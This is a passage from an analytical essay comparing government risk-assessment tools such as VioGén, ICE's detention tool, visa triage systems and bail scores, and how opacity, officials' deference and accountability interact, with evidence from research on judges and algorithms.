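| VioGén | High: the exact formula is secret | Unclear: police accept about 95% of scores, with no baseline | Medium: the press has exposed deaths, but the ministry withholds the scores |
| ICE's risk tool | High: outsiders needed lawsuits to learn the rules | Mixed: staff accepted detention but often rejected release | High: releases stayed rare despite court orders |
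| IPIC | High: disclosure took a year and is incomplete | Unclear: there is no public acceptance rate | High: no regulator or court is known to have ruled on how it selects people |
| UK visa streaming | High: applicants might not know they had a colour | Unclear: no court examined how much the colour mattered | Medium: a lawsuit ended it, without new decisions for those refused |
| Canadian visa triage | Medium: documents are public, but not a person's own result | Low: officers who refuse people do not see the analysis | Medium: outside experts reviewed it, but officers cannot explain it |
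| US police face recognition | High: police have hidden searches from courts | High in the known wrongful arrests, otherwise unclear | Medium: some victims win settlements, often years later |

Opacity is high in six of the eight rows, so critics are right that it recurs. Deference, which the loop needs to connect opacity with unclear responsibility, is the least understood of the three problems. It is rated unclear in four rows, and nobody outside the agency can say how much officials defer to those tools.

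The ICE tool is the clearest exception to the claim that officials defer to what they cannot examine. Before June 2017, officers often rejected its recommendations to release people but almost never its recommendations to detain them. The same officers were using the same tool, so their own preferences are a better explanation for the difference than its opacity, which cannot account for it.

The Canadian triage system shows that opacity can even prevent deference, because officers cannot follow an analysis that the department hides from them. Disclosure may also fail to reach the people affected. Applicants were still guessing what had counted against them after the department published documents about the model.

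Police rarely change VioGén's scores even though the tool uses simple arithmetic, so simple arithmetic does not guarantee frequent overrides. Because the weights are secret, however, the case does not show how officers would treat a simple formula they could check.

The PSA seems to support the critics' argument, since its formula is public and the judge in Dane County mostly stuck to his or her own decisions. But the judge also read a police account and heard two lawyers, which may have mattered more than the public formula. Only one judge took part in the trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, as Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, so it would be risky to generalise from it.

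Raji and Liu also question whether the trial shows what would happen if the judge saw the PSA in every case. They model the probability that a judge follows a recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently. In one version, this probability rises with the share of earlier cases in which she saw the tool. Suppose she starts to rely on it only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases. She would never defer in a trial that showed it to her in half of them, but she would defer every time once the court used it in every case.

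That example is deliberately extreme, and the trial did find some deference. In another version of the model, the judge relies on the tool less each time she learns it was wrong, so deference would fall with experience. Raji and Liu used simulations to show that such effects could distort a trial's results, but did not show that this happened in Dane County.

### How these cases came to light

Most of these tools became known because something went wrong. Lawsuits revealed how the ICE tool and the British visa tool worked, wrongful arrests drew attention to face recognition, and killings led journalists to examine VioGén. Cases found this way cannot show how common the problems are, and they can make unrelated problems appear connected.

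If each of the three problems affected 30% of 1,000 government tools, independently of the others, 27 tools would have all three by chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000). If only those 27 caused a scandal, every case the public heard about would have all three problems, and it would look certain that the problems cause one another in a loop, even though they don't.

The opposite mistake is also possible, with opacity seeming to protect against deference. Suppose any one problem is enough to attract attention, so the public learns of the 657 tools with at least one. Deference would affect 30% of the known opaque tools but 59% of the known tools that are not opaque, because a tool that is not opaque must have another problem to be on the list.

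Real cases come to light in both ways, and some never do. The most opaque tools may be missing from this comparison, because a tool that nobody outside the agency has heard of cannot cause a scandal. The two tools rated least opaque, the PSA and Canada's triage system, are also the two whose makers or owners published a lot about them. Openness may have improved these tools, or people with a fairly good tool may be more willing to publish details about it.

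A biased set of cases can still disprove a claim that something always happens. ICE's staff often rejected an opaque tool's advice, so opacity does not always lead to deference, however the case became public. But the cases cannot show how common such exceptions are among all tools.

### Officials without software

An official who decides without software can also be opaque. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton on bail decisions, in which a rule with only two factors best predicted the choices of 75.5% of participants. Dhami later found the same pattern in records from two British courts. An older American study found that judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Their reliance on the prosecutor resembles deference to software, and a defendant who asked them for reasons would have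 received a misleading answer.

*Human decisions and machine predictions*, a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, is the best-known comparison between judges and an algorithm. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases to predict whether defendants would miss court or commit a crime, then simulated the results of letting the model choose whom to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the simulation, the model's choices could cut crime by up to 24.7% or the jail population by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. The gain a court got would depend on how many people it chose to release.

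The judges were inconsistent, releasing defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people at every level of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of something minor and were too harsh on low-risk people facing a serious charge. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general habits without their day-to-day variation.

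These gains depend on several assumptions:

- To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that the courts assigned cases to judges at random. Someone whom a strict judge jails will often resemble someone whom a lenient judge releases, and the second person's behaviour indicates what the first might have done.
- This does not work for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, the researchers tried different assumptions about what the judges might have seen that was missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo.
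- The law told these judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. If they also cared about other things, such as a defendant's job or family, some apparent mistakes were really different priorities. The researchers checked for this and the gains held up.
- "Crime" in the simulation mostly meant missing a court date.

The biggest assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation is that courts would follow the algorithm's recommendations. Judges often reject the advice they receive, and the Dane County trial found no clear improvement when a judge saw the PSA, though the PSA is also much simpler than the simulated algorithm. The simulation showed considerable room to improve judges' decisions, but not that giving judges a score would improve them.

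Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. An algorithm did better than judges when it replaced them only in the kinds of cases where they made those mistakes. When it replaced them in all cases, whether it did better depended on how one weighs jailing people against the harm they might do. This suggests that choosing between judges and algorithms may matter less than knowing which cases each handles badly.

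So the fair comparison is between how opaque decisions are with a tool and how opaque they were before it. Sometimes a tool makes them less opaque. Because the tool had recorded a risk rating for each person, the plaintiffs in New York could show that ICE had begun to detain nearly all low-risk people. Without those ratings, ICE could more easily have claimed that the people it arrested had become more dangerous.

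### Do courts, borders and police forces differ?

Putri and Syahrina conclude that automation affects officials' discretion differently across sectors. In their review, police keep the most discretion, while employment offices lose the most because sorting jobseekers into categories was already standardised. Courts fall in between because software may prepare a case but a judge still decides it.

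The evidence about courts and police is far too limited to support that ranking. Of the 21 studies, 13 concern welfare and health, only one concerns policing, and none concerns border agencies. The policing study examines a Dutch system that gives advice on national security, which its users insisted was not binding. It provides little evidence about Spanish officers using VioGén scores or American detectives using face matches. The review also covered only open-access articles in English from one database.

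The one court study, by Kolkman and colleagues, looked at Dutch software that helps paralegals prepare cases for a hearing. Paralegals correctly predicted the judge's decision 67% of the time without the software and 48% of the time with it. This is worrying for the paralegals' work, but the judges could still ignore the draft and decide after hearing the person. The software is also a different kind of tool from a bail score.

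Differences within a sector can be as large as those between sectors. Employment offices in Poland, Sweden and Portugal did similar work with similar profiling software. Polish offices overrode their system in fewer than 4% of cases, and Swedish officials could rarely depart from theirs. But Portuguese counsellors kept most of their discretion, partly because their system was poorly integrated and used data from 2009 and 2010.

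Immigration decisions vary widely even without software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies finding extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. At ICE, the rate at which staff dissented from the same tool ranged from about 4% to 30% between 2012 and 2016, so a single figure for how much border agencies defer would not mean much.
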